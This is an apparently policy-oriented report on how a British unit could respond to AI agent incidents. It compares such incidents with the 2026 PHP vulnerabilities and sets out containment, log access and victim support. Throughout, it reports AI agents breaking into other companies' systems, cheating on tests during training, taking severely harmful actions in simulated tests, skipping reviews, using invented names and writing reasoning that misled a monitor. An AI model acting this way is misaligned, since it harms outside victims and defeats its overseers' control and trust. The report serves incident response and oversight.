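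Manifold counted 59 incidents worldwide in 15 months, or about four a month, far fewer than the serious cyber attacks that the NCSC handles in the UK alone. Based on these public numbers, a British unit for AI agent incidents would spend much more time investigating and preparing than responding to emergencies. The true number of incidents is surely higher, since OpenAI alone notified more than 59 organisations.

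### Six classes of incident

The cases above fall into three classes: an agent exceeding its task, a test reaching real systems, and a near miss. The other three classes in the table are based mainly on reasoning about what could happen. An incident can change class as it develops, as OpenAI's did when agents that had been disrupting an internal server reached Hugging Face.

| Class | Example | Who should lead | Is a new unit needed? |
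|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its task inside its operator's systems | OpenAI's agents overload an internal server on 4 July | The operator | No |
| A test reaches real systems | Hugging Face; Anthropic's four intrusions; AISI's exercise | An agent unit, with the NCSC helping victims | Yes |
| A person directs an agent to do harm | A reported ransomware attack (unverified) | Police and the NCSC | Only for technical advice |
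| Someone steals a model, or a copy runs outside its developer's control | None among the cases above | Police and intelligence agencies for the theft; an agent unit for the running copy | Yes, for the copy |
| A widely used model fails in an essential service | None among the cases above | The service and its regulator | Only if several sectors fail together |
| A near miss | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | The operator, reporting to a central body | Yes, to collect and compare reports |

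When an agent misbehaves inside its operator's own systems, for example by deleting the company's files, the operator has the access and the motive to deal with it, so sending in officials would add little. The government would still benefit from hearing about it afterwards, because an internal incident can precede an attack on another organisation. The server overload at OpenAI came a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

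The case for a unit is strongest when AI agents in a test reach real systems. The NCSC already knows how to help a company remove an intruder, but someone also has to identify the operator, get the agents switched off and find out whether other copies are doing the same thing elsewhere. This work needs people who understand how agents behave and can reach the right person at a developer outside working hours.

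This work doesn't strictly require a new organisation. The United States has so far relied on existing agencies. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued on 20 October, covering incident response from preparation to reporting. Voluntary guidance may improve how companies respond, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for investigating when two companies each hold half the evidence. The UK could give that task to a team within the NCSC, and the argument for doing the work would be the same as with a new organisation.

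Police would lead the response to crimes committed with AI agents. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* relays a claim by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, that more than 30 types of AI agent attacked one of his customers, stole data and encrypted its whole file system within 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. Nobody has independently verified his account. If it is right, the attack was unusually fast, but the victim needed restored systems and a police investigation, like any other ransomware victim. An agent unit could help by asking the model's developer to trace and close the attacker's account. Police and the health agencies would together lead the response if someone used AI to plan a biological attack.

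In the first hours of an incident, nobody can tell whether an agent is working for a criminal or has slipped out of its operator's control. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, which was sensible given what it knew, and learned only later that it had been caught up in someone's test. If crimes and "agentic" incidents had separate hotlines, victims would have to know which kind they were dealing with before they called.

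A stolen model would be the hardest case to contain. A developer can close a customer's account or, as OpenAI did, lock a model away in restricted storage, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's computers. Responders would have to find the machines and persuade or compel hosting companies to turn them off, probably in several countries. Intelligence agencies and police have experience tracking down servers, but they would need advice on what the copy could do and how it might react to a partial shutdown. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out in the three intrusions it first disclosed. On the evidence here, such incidents remain hypothetical, so they justify exercises more than a large permanent staff.

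Banks are already preparing for the failure of AI agents they depend on. In November, Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported, citing Reuters interviews with industry sources, that several American banks were restricting what their agents could access. One source described backup plans for keeping services running if a bank had to shut down an agent. No bank had suffered an incident. Financial regulators already supervise such planning, and hospitals and power companies have their own regulators.

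A unit would be useful if one model failed in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. If a faulty change to a popular AI model caused similar disruption, each regulator would see the damage in its own sector, and someone would need to deal with the developer for all of them.

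Near misses need no emergency response, but they are worth collecting because they show which defences nearly failed. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue on 27 June had only their own company's experience to go on. A central body that had seen similar alerts elsewhere could have told them to take theirs more seriously. However, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, warned that the reporting duty the UK is considering might apply only to operators of essential services. OpenAI would then not have had to report its June alert.

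### Did the agents "go rogue"?

The press mostly uses the word "rogue", as in the Scientific American headline *AI agents went rogue again*. Bernard Montel complains that the word deflects blame, and the cases give him plenty of support. OpenAI removed the safeguards, set tasks that none of its models had solved and let the test continue after an alert. Anthropic and its supplier left an internet connection open. AISI deliberately opened an internet connection and had no live monitoring.

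Companies have reasons to like the word "rogue". The agents had used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose chief technology officer spoke of "the rogue agent" while explaining that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) calls the same events "accidental cyberattacks", which at least implies that someone caused them by accident. OpenAI prefers "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That term is more precise, since a misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions, but it still attributes the fault to the model.

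METR argues that the behaviour needs investigating whoever is to blame. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to establish whether an agent deceived people, whether copies colluded and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One of its investigators on the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last such warning.

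Anthropic's change of mind is the best evidence for METR's position. In July the company thought its models' intrusions were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had acted on false information. Before its later assessment, it reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. If Anthropic had stopped investigating once it found the open connection, it would have fixed the network but learned much less about the models.

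An investigation like this need not excuse the company. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had then reinforced it, which may have contributed to the attack. OpenAI designed and ran that training, so the search for the cause of the agents' behaviour led back to the company's own decisions. Montel and METR therefore disagree less than they first appear to.

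The word "rogue" could still cause trouble because, as Professional Security reported, it appears in the new unit's remit. Opus 4.7 had instructions to attack a company with a particular name, and it attacked a real company with that name. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably argue that this was a configuration error and that nothing had gone rogue. If the remit covered any agent's unauthorised access to other people's systems, investigators could start work before anyone had established who was at fault.

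## How does AI incident response differ from cyber incident response?

The first hours of the response are much the same, because a server needs the same urgent treatment whether an AI agent or a criminal broke into it. The two differ later, when responders have to work out why the attack happened and stop it from happening again. Often only the AI's developer has the records they need, and no patch can remove a tendency that a model has learned.

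### How cyber incident response works

Suppose a criminal logs in to a council's payroll server with a stolen password. In preparation, the council should already have made backups, worked out whom to call and decided who may shut the server down. Detection is the alert about a 3 a.m. login from an unusual place. During analysis, staff rule out a payroll clerk logging in on holiday and find out which files the intruder opened. Containment means disconnecting the server and cancelling the password. Eradication removes anything the intruder left behind, such as a hidden account, and closes the weakness that let them in. Recovery restores the data and returns the server to use. Finally, the council draws lessons and might start requiring a code from staff phones as well as a password.

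NIST, the US standards institute, used to arrange these steps in a cycle of four phases. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cycle with six continuous functions: govern, identify and protect for preparation, and detect, respond and recover for the incident itself. When NIST published the old version in 2012, organisations usually dealt with an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guidance encourages organisations to share lessons as they learn them.

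NIST defines an incident as anything that endangers information or computer systems without lawful authority, whoever or whatever caused it, so a break-in by an AI agent qualifies. But Nelson and colleagues give seven examples that all involve an attacker, and they assume that organisations can't control their adversaries' methods. When the intruder is a company's own agent, the company chose its tools, permissions and instructions.

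In the UK, the organisation under attack does most of the response itself or pays specialists to do it. The NCSC helps with the most serious cases, publishes advice and runs a free Early Warning service, which notifies organisations of potential threats on their networks, according to Professional Security's *Security issue affecting PHP*. The NCSC is not a regulator and can't order a company to switch anything off.

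### The PHP vulnerabilities

The PHP flaws that caused the emergency of October 2026 were ordinary software bugs, although AI helped to find them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reported that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known about the underlying fault since 2024 but couldn't work out how to exploit or fix it. On 30 July the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools, at the Foundation's request. By 11 August a Calif researcher had found a way to exploit the fault. Daniel Card, a security consultant, pointed out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human had decided where the model should look.

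The repair took two months of private work, and the Foundation planned to release it on 22 October. According to the Foundation's timeline in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, so the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. About half an hour after the Foundation announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of the attack working. The next morning Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the repair in confidence, released it more than six hours early. Attackers could then study the repaired software for clues to the weakness while most users were still waiting for it.

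Some attackers may not have needed the clues. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reported that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the announcement and millions soon afterwards.

LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reported that the NCSC advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't protect immediately. Besides the 32 British government services that went offline, four were partly unavailable, according to LBC's *The most severe flaw in software history*. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its own advice on the flaws. On 26 October, CISA went further than the NCSC could and gave US federal civilian agencies three days to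 install the repair.

Only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed three weeks after the repair. The largest case in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) involved 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, from which attackers took passwords and private keys. But the response can't fully explain the low number, because about 29 million of the 46 million servers in one survey were still vulnerable two weeks after the release. That count is rough, since outside scans of PHP servers produced both false positives and false negatives. The security company Kaspersky attributed the small number of break-ins to technical difficulty, because an attack that works on one server often fails on another with different settings.

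### The two cases side by side

In the PHP case, AI helped to find a weakness that people then tried to exploit. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack themselves.

| Stage | PHP vulnerabilities | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Maintainers and companies worked on a repair for two months | OpenAI had monitoring and on-call staff, but its test environment left a way out to the internet |
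| Detection | Researchers reported the flaws before the first known attacks | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI discovered its own part days later |
| Analysis | Each organisation checked which of its systems used PHP | The two companies had to put their records together to identify the source |
| Containment | Owners took sites offline or filtered their traffic | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI blocked the test |
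| Eradication | Owners installed the repaired version | OpenAI withdrew the research model and versions derived from it |
| Recovery | Sites came back after updating, but millions of servers stayed vulnerable | OpenAI retired the model instead of returning it to use |
| Lessons | The PHP Foundation admitted a "structural failure"; OpenAI proposed a procedure for future flaws | METR and Redwood Research studied why the agents had attacked |

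Anyone with a PHP server could act on the public advice without knowing who was attacking. Hugging Face could also protect itself without that knowledge, but it couldn't stop the agents from attacking others.

### What changes when an AI system is the cause

**Preparation.** Most companies prepare only for being attacked, but a company that runs AI agents also has to prepare for its agents attacking others. The NCSC's interim advice, as summarised in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is to run agents in an isolated environment, make their activity easy for outsiders to trace to its owner, and always be able to "pull the plug". Traceability is a useful addition to ordinary practice because a legitimate company, unlike a criminal, can be expected to label its traffic with a name and an emergency telephone number. If OpenAI's agents had carried such a label, Hugging Face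 might have known whom to call on the first day. Labels can still fail when an agent finds a route its owner didn't plan for, and OpenAI's agents had used another company's application.

**Detection.** The victim sees strange traffic, while the agent's operator may be able to see the instructions and actions that produced it. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider can sometimes spot an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all its customers. A large AI developer is in a similar position if it monitors activity on its systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight of AI systems, because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

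Responders usually try to infer what an attacker wants, because a ransomware gang and a spy will behave differently once inside. An AI agent's goal is harder to infer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test result, and the files they took would not have made that obvious to the victim. To make sense of the attack, investigators needed the test's instructions, the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning, all of which OpenAI held.

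The developer may not always have these records. Some business customers have agreements that the developer won't keep their prompts, and anyone can run an openly released model on their own machines without its developer seeing anything. Even a complete record needs careful reading, because an agent's written reasoning can be misleading. It misled one of the monitors that Anthropic tested.

Repeating the event may not reproduce the problem either. A model usually picks its words partly at random, and small differences early in a task can change what an agent does later. In AISI's July exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, an investigator who repeated the exercise ten times would have a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions, and would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The 8% is an average over seven models,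 and one of them took most of the actions, so the number of runs needed would vary a lot between models.

**Containment.** Every copy of an AI model has the same fault, but so did every server running the same version of PHP. Who controls the copies matters more. OpenAI ran its research model on its own machines and still took nine days to shut down every version it found. That was slow for a company acting on its own systems, but nobody could have updated the world's PHP servers in that time. An openly released model would be harder to contain than either, because its copies would be as scattered as PHP servers and their owners would have no fix to install.

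Speed is also a weaker distinction than it first appears, because ordinary cyber attacks have sped up too. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber security coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *Tech debt coming due* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for somebody to demonstrate how to exploit a new flaw, and another month or two for criminals to adopt the method. He said the delay is now hours or days. The Cabinet Office expects that a major agent incident could outpace the emergencies governments plan for, and it may be right, but in the agent incidents of 2026 people often had time to act. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the test continue. A faster response system wouldn't have helped if they still didn't recognise what was happening.

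AI and cyber incident response differ most at the **eradication** stage. PHP's engineers could find the faulty code and rewrite it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can yet reliably identify and delete the ones that make it cheat on tests. A developer can instead restrict, retrain or withdraw the model.

Restricting a model means reducing its permissions or adding filters around it. This is quick, but the tendency remains and may reappear if someone removes the filter, as testers often do. Retraining can make the behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the company's simulated test but still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time. A PHP repair that left servers open to attack that often would be unacceptable. Withdrawal is the surest remedy, but it takes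 the model away from everyone who relies on it. OpenAI could retire a research model with little disruption to the public, but withdrawing a model that hospitals use would create another emergency.

However, patching is complicated in practice. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), so their owners often had to upgrade other software as well. OpenAI now recommends using frontier models to look for ways around a patch before releasing it, which implies that the first attempt may fail.

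**Recovery.** A PHP server is ready to return once its owner has updated it and checked that nobody broke in beforehand. It is harder to decide when a model is ready. If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no bad behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of clean tests. Among 1,200 agents, roughly the number in OpenAI's exercise, that would mean about 12 misbehaving. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which the developer can't be sure of. Somebody therefore has to decide what rate is acceptable, and the best-informed person usually works for the company that wants the model back in service.

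Lessons from an AI agent incident may be harder to share than lessons from a cyber incident. The PHP Foundation could publish one advisory that every server owner could use. The most useful lessons from an agent incident may concern how the developer trained the model. The developer might prefer to keep that information private, and other companies can apply the lessons only to their own training.

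### What stays the same

Hugging Face contained an intrusion into its systems before it knew that an AI developer was responsible. This is good evidence that the first steps of a response don't depend on the cause. A victim should isolate the affected machines, cancel any password or key that the intruder may have seen, preserve the logs and tell the people whose data is at risk.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that the US agencies told organisations to list the systems that relied on PHP, keep fuller logs, watch for suspicious activity and disconnect what they couldn't repair. This advice would work almost as well against an AI agent. Switching off an agent doesn't cancel the passwords it has copied, just as installing an update doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

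The operator of an agent has the same duties in its own systems as in a cyber incident, but it should also keep the agent's instructions, its actions, its messages to other agents and the exact version of the model, because a later version may behave differently. Notification arguably matters more than after an ordinary attack, because a company that finds another organisation's passwords among its agents' files can tell that organisation the same day, whereas a criminal would not normally tell the victim.

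### What NERV and the Cyber Shield would add

NERV and the National Cyber Shield would strengthen ordinary cyber defence, whether the attacker is a human or an AI. There seem to be many flaws for NERV to find. The AI minister claimed that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

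NERV could have helped in October if it had existed. PHP is often hidden inside other products, so many organisations struggled to find out where they had it. A national centre that had already mapped exposed systems could have told a hospital which machines to disconnect, instead of leaving it to search during the attacks. But the next bottleneck will be fixing the flaws, since the PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. If NERV finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, it will accumulate a list of unfixed flaws that criminals would want to steal.

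It will also have to decide which findings matter. Daniel said attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6% of vulnerabilities, and he saw no sign of that share rising. If that held for NERV, only 50 or 60 of every 1,000 flaws would lead to an attack. Identifying those in advance would save a great deal of work, but is harder than producing the list.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the Cyber Shield would use "red" agents to search for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against threats in real time. The NCSC also plans to automatically scan critical British networks and block websites and networks known to be malicious. Organisations would keep control of the agents on their own systems. The NCSC intends to start with government and critical infrastructure, and has acknowledged that the project faces "significant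 delivery challenges".

Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, has explained why defenders may find it hard to automate as quickly as attackers. Criminals can let an agent break things on somebody else's network, but a defender's agent could cause the harm it was meant to prevent, for example by wrongly disconnecting a hospital's records system. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he therefore recommended starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising a person rather than changing a system directly. This is sensible, but it means the Shield probably won't match the speed of an automated attack in its early years.

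The Shield might block a stray agent's traffic to British networks while someone looked for its operator, but it couldn't switch the agent off at its source or judge whether a retrained version was safe. It would also add powerful agents to sensitive systems, so the NCSC will need to follow its own advice about being able to shut them down.

### Does this work need a separate body?

Two American projects tried to deal with AI incidents before the events of 2026, and both built on existing cyber practice. Carnegie Mellon University, which had hosted the first computer emergency team in 1988, announced an AI Security Incident Response Team in late 2023. The team was based at the university's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. Its job was to collect and analyse reports of weaknesses and attacks involving AI systems, and to work with the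 makers on a remedy. The institute's staff later published lessons from coordinating the disclosure of AI flaws. The outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026 came instead from METR and Redwood Research.

CISA followed in January 2025 with its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on two exercises with companies and other agencies. It gave companies checklists for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related incidents and weaknesses with CISA, and explained how CISA would use and share that information. That July, the White House recommended that CISA revise its response playbooks to account for AI. The agencies did not publish their practices for AI agents until October 2026.

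Carnegie Mellon's team and CISA's playbook both dealt mainly with people attacking AI systems. That priority was reasonable at the time and suited organisations that already knew how to handle software flaws, but it left open what to do when a legitimate company's model attacks someone else.

The case against a new body is that cyber teams regularly face unfamiliar attackers and learn as they go, and they didn't need a separate organisation for ransomware. A second body would also have to agree with the first on who leads, who speaks to the victim and who may see the evidence. The PHP response shows the risk of sharing sensitive work among many organisations, since one released a video by mistake and another ignored the agreed release time. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation with several response teams make them part of a single coordinated entity. Their advice is for a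 single organisation, but the reasoning applies to a government too.

The case for a new body rests on expertise in models and access to their developers. An experienced cyber responder can remove an agent from a network but may not know how many times to rerun a test, whether a derived model is likely to share the fault or how to interpret an agent's written reasoning. AISI has staff who do this sort of work every day. It would be wasteful for the NCSC to train a second group, and unwise for its responders to learn these skills during an emergency.

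Access to AI companies is a weaker argument for a separate organisation, because cyber agencies already deal with them. LBC's *‘Limited’ Government services temporarily offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* reports that officials were working closely with OpenAI during the PHP emergency. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposed procedure for future software flaws, which brings governments in at the third of five stages, after the maintainers have begun a repair and some affected organisations have had a head start. That may be reasonable for a secret flaw that nobody is exploiting, but it would be far too late for an AI agent that is already inside another company's network.

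The UK therefore has a good case for specialist AI responders but a much weaker one for putting them in a separate organisation. Victims could keep calling the NCSC, which would bring in the specialists when it suspected that an AI agent was involved. Wherever they work, the specialists will need access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate in October, when it was helping to fix somebody else's software, but in July, when its own agents had done the damage, it decided which dates the outside investigators could examine.

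## How would a response unit work, from first report to published lessons?

The Budget gave the National Agentic Security Unit £40 million to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". As far as published documents show, by early December 2026 the government had not named the unit's host, head or start date, or said how many staff it would have or whether they could order a company to do anything. The unit is missing from techUK's 9 November list of the Budget's AI security funding and from *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's early December press release on the Budget's security money and a new Cabinet committee on AI.

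New public bodies often take more than five weeks to appoint a head and find an office, so the silence doesn't mean ministers have dropped the idea. The next obvious place for details was the National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, but that plan was originally due by the end of 2025, as Martin reported in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (2026).

The most likely hosts for the unit are the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in October were working together on the problem. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. They had a legal right to enter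 the mills, but nobody has announced whether the unit's staff could enter a data centre.

There is no official procedure, so the best guides are the cases of 2026 and three earlier proposals. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, sets out what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in *AI incident reporting* (2024) that the government should build its own capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents. RAND, an American research organisation, dealt with the gravest cases in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), and divided the work into detection, escalation and containment.

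### Receiving a report

A report might come from a victim, a developer, a hosting company or a researcher. The unit's duty officer has to decide whether an AI agent could be involved and whether the activity is continuing. The officer shouldn't wait for proof of either, because a victim usually sees only strange traffic.

The NCSC's figures give an idea of how many reports a response unit might have to read to find the serious ones. It received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, and 337 of them needed its support, according to IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Of those 337, 80 were nationally significant, or about one in every 23 reports received.

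This step fails most simply when nobody notices anything to report. In *Cyber security*, Miller said that when his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems. This all happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, where people rarely look.

Related incidents may also be reported separately, without anyone noticing the link. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public software library, and that researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. If the researchers are right, there was evidence of trouble with OpenAI's agents about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. A unit that kept server addresses and account names from every report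 in one searchable record might spot such a link.

### Judging severity

A senior responder then decides how many people to commit and whether to alert a minister immediately. The responder needs to know what the agent can reach and whether its operator can stop it, because the damage so far is a poor guide on its own. For example, an agent still running with a hospital's administrator password is an emergency even if it has harmed nobody. If an agent deleted a small company's customer database and then stopped, it has done real harm, but there is nothing left to contain.

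The same report from a victim would also deserve a higher rating if the agent ran on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra rather than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* covered AISI's tests of the two newer OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in on every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, though, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

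RAND wanted governments to agree in advance on when to escalate. This is sensible because people under pressure tend to find reasons to wait, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June. But if the unit treats every odd log entry as a national emergency, developers will stop reporting minor problems to it. For the worst cases, the decision would pass to ministers, who already manage national emergencies through the COBR committee.

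### Obtaining logs and access to the model

The lead investigator has to decide what evidence to ask for, and needs records from both the victim and the operator. The most urgent request is that nobody delete anything, because many companies erase logs automatically after a few weeks and a cloud machine's memory is lost when its owner shuts it down.

Even a cooperative company may hand over incomplete records, as Anthropic's missed batch shows. An outside investigator should therefore ask how the company searched as well as what it found. NSA (2026) and partner agencies, including the NCSC, warned in guidance published in April that accountability is hard to trace in agentic systems because they are opaque.

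Investigators need different levels of access to the model for different tasks. A customer account lets them query the released version, but that version may have filters that the agent in the incident lacked. To rerun the incident properly, they need the same version of the model, with the same tools and the same safeguards switched on or off. Studying why the model behaved as it did may also require access to its internal workings, which developers guard closely. AISI has agreements to test models before release, but these don't necessarily cover an investigation into the developer.

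Investigators would also have to keep their reruns of an incident disconnected from the internet. After AISI's own incident in July, a response unit that caused a new break-in while studying an earlier one would take a long time to regain its reputation.

For now, all this depends on consent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in November, would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, as Miller noted.

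### Containment

No single organisation can switch off everything that an agent might be using.

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the agent | The agent, its passwords and its tools | Copies or tasks that it doesn't know about |
| The model's developer | A customer's access, a feature, or the model for everyone it serves | Copies on other people's machines |
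| The cloud provider | Rented machines, storage and accounts | Anything hosted elsewhere |
| The network operator | Traffic to and from known addresses | The agent itself, which may find another route |
| The victim | Its own systems, accounts and connections | The agent's attacks on anyone else |
| The state | Traffic to sites it can have blocked; otherwise only what the law lets it order others to stop | Machines abroad, without foreign help |

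The responders should usually start with the company running the agent, because it can stop the agent without affecting anybody else. In interim advice issued in August 2026, the NCSC told these companies to be able to "pull the plug". It also told them to add their own safeguards wherever a failure would do more damage than they could tolerate, as Professional Security reported. The advice is voluntary, and formal guidance was still to come.

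Besides a button, following it requires someone who can stop the agent "immediately, without a meeting", as Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx pointed out in the same article. He argued that a company that can't name the person who would do so at 2 a.m. is running an experiment on live systems. Many companies may be in that position. Black Duck, another security company, found that only 30% of teams had a formally governed process for AI coding tools. Both companies sell security products, but Parikh's test is fair and costs nothing to apply.

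If the operator can't be reached, responders can go to the developer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams described measures between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. A developer can block particular users, limit how often they may call the model, remove a feature such as web browsing, or forbid a type of use. They recommended that developers write these options into their contracts, so that a customer can't claim a right to uninterrupted service. Narrow measures can stop a misbehaving agent without cutting off a hospital that uses the same model.

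The cloud provider and network operator come next, and both have less information. A provider may know that a machine is sending hostile traffic but not whether an agent or a person is responsible. A network operator that blocks an address may cut off other customers who share it. The victim has full control, but only over its own systems. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that officials took services offline as a precaution when attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, believed the attackers had used AI tools, but the department didn't need to establish that before acting. Benefit payments continued, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

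Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The government rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar, the government argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

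The TechRadar article, by an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, supported the government. He argued that a large organisation runs thousands of models and services, so responders should cut off the particular passwords and connections that an agent is using. That is the right first step. But he also treated the issue as settled on the grounds that no emergency power would have prevented the incidents of 2026. That goes too far, because such a power is meant to end an incident, and it would matter if a company refused to stop. It would not have helped with OpenAI's delay in July, however, which happened because the company did not know where all the versions of its model were.

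### Why open weights defeat most of these options

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable computers can run the model. While a developer keeps the file private, customers have to send their requests to the developer's machines, and the developer can refuse them. Once the developer publishes the file, it can no longer refuse requests, because people can run the model without going through it.

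The most useful row of the table doesn't apply to open models because, as with a stolen model, the developer has no account to close and no log to read. The developer can issue a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and users can retrain the old one to remove its safeguards. A website that hosts the file can take it down, which prevents some new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams limited their proposals to models that the developer still controls, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable on open ones. Narayan conceded a similar point when he said that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

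The remaining options depend on finding the machines. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many people rent, so a cloud provider can often shut down a copy once somebody has identified it. Responders therefore have some hope of stopping a single stray agent, but much less of stopping many copies spread over many countries, or a smaller model on privately owned computers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, considers three options for the extreme case: shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing another AI system to hunt the rogue one. All of them might fail, and they could do enormous damage themselves. A British unit with £40 million would have no use for any of them and would do better to prepare for incidents it could plausibly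 contain.

### Tracing copies and accounts

After stopping the visible agent, responders still have to list every account, password and machine it used, search each one for further activity, and repeat the search on whatever they find. They stop when a full round turns up nothing new. Health officials trace the contacts of an infected person in much the same way.

The developer or operator does most of this work because it holds the records, and the unit decides whether to accept its assurance that the search is complete. The typical mistake is to accept that assurance too soon, while another version of the model is still running, as one was at OpenAI. An agent may also have used invented names, as AISI's did, and those names won't appear in any company's customer list.

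Investigating one victim can also reveal others. The owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's model needed a warning, and investigators could use their logs to help establish whether the damage had spread further.

### Supporting victims

The agent unit would pass its information to the NCSC, which would be the natural body to contact victims because it already does so. In the year to August 2026, its Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations that someone might have broken into their systems, according to IT Pro.

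Responders should warn a victim before they are sure of all the facts, and mark clearly what is still a guess. An early warning may turn out to be wrong, but waiting for a thorough investigation may leave it too late to prevent further damage. The message should cover which systems the agent reached, what it copied, whether it is still active and which passwords to change. Later the victim will also want confirmation that the operator has deleted any data the agent took.

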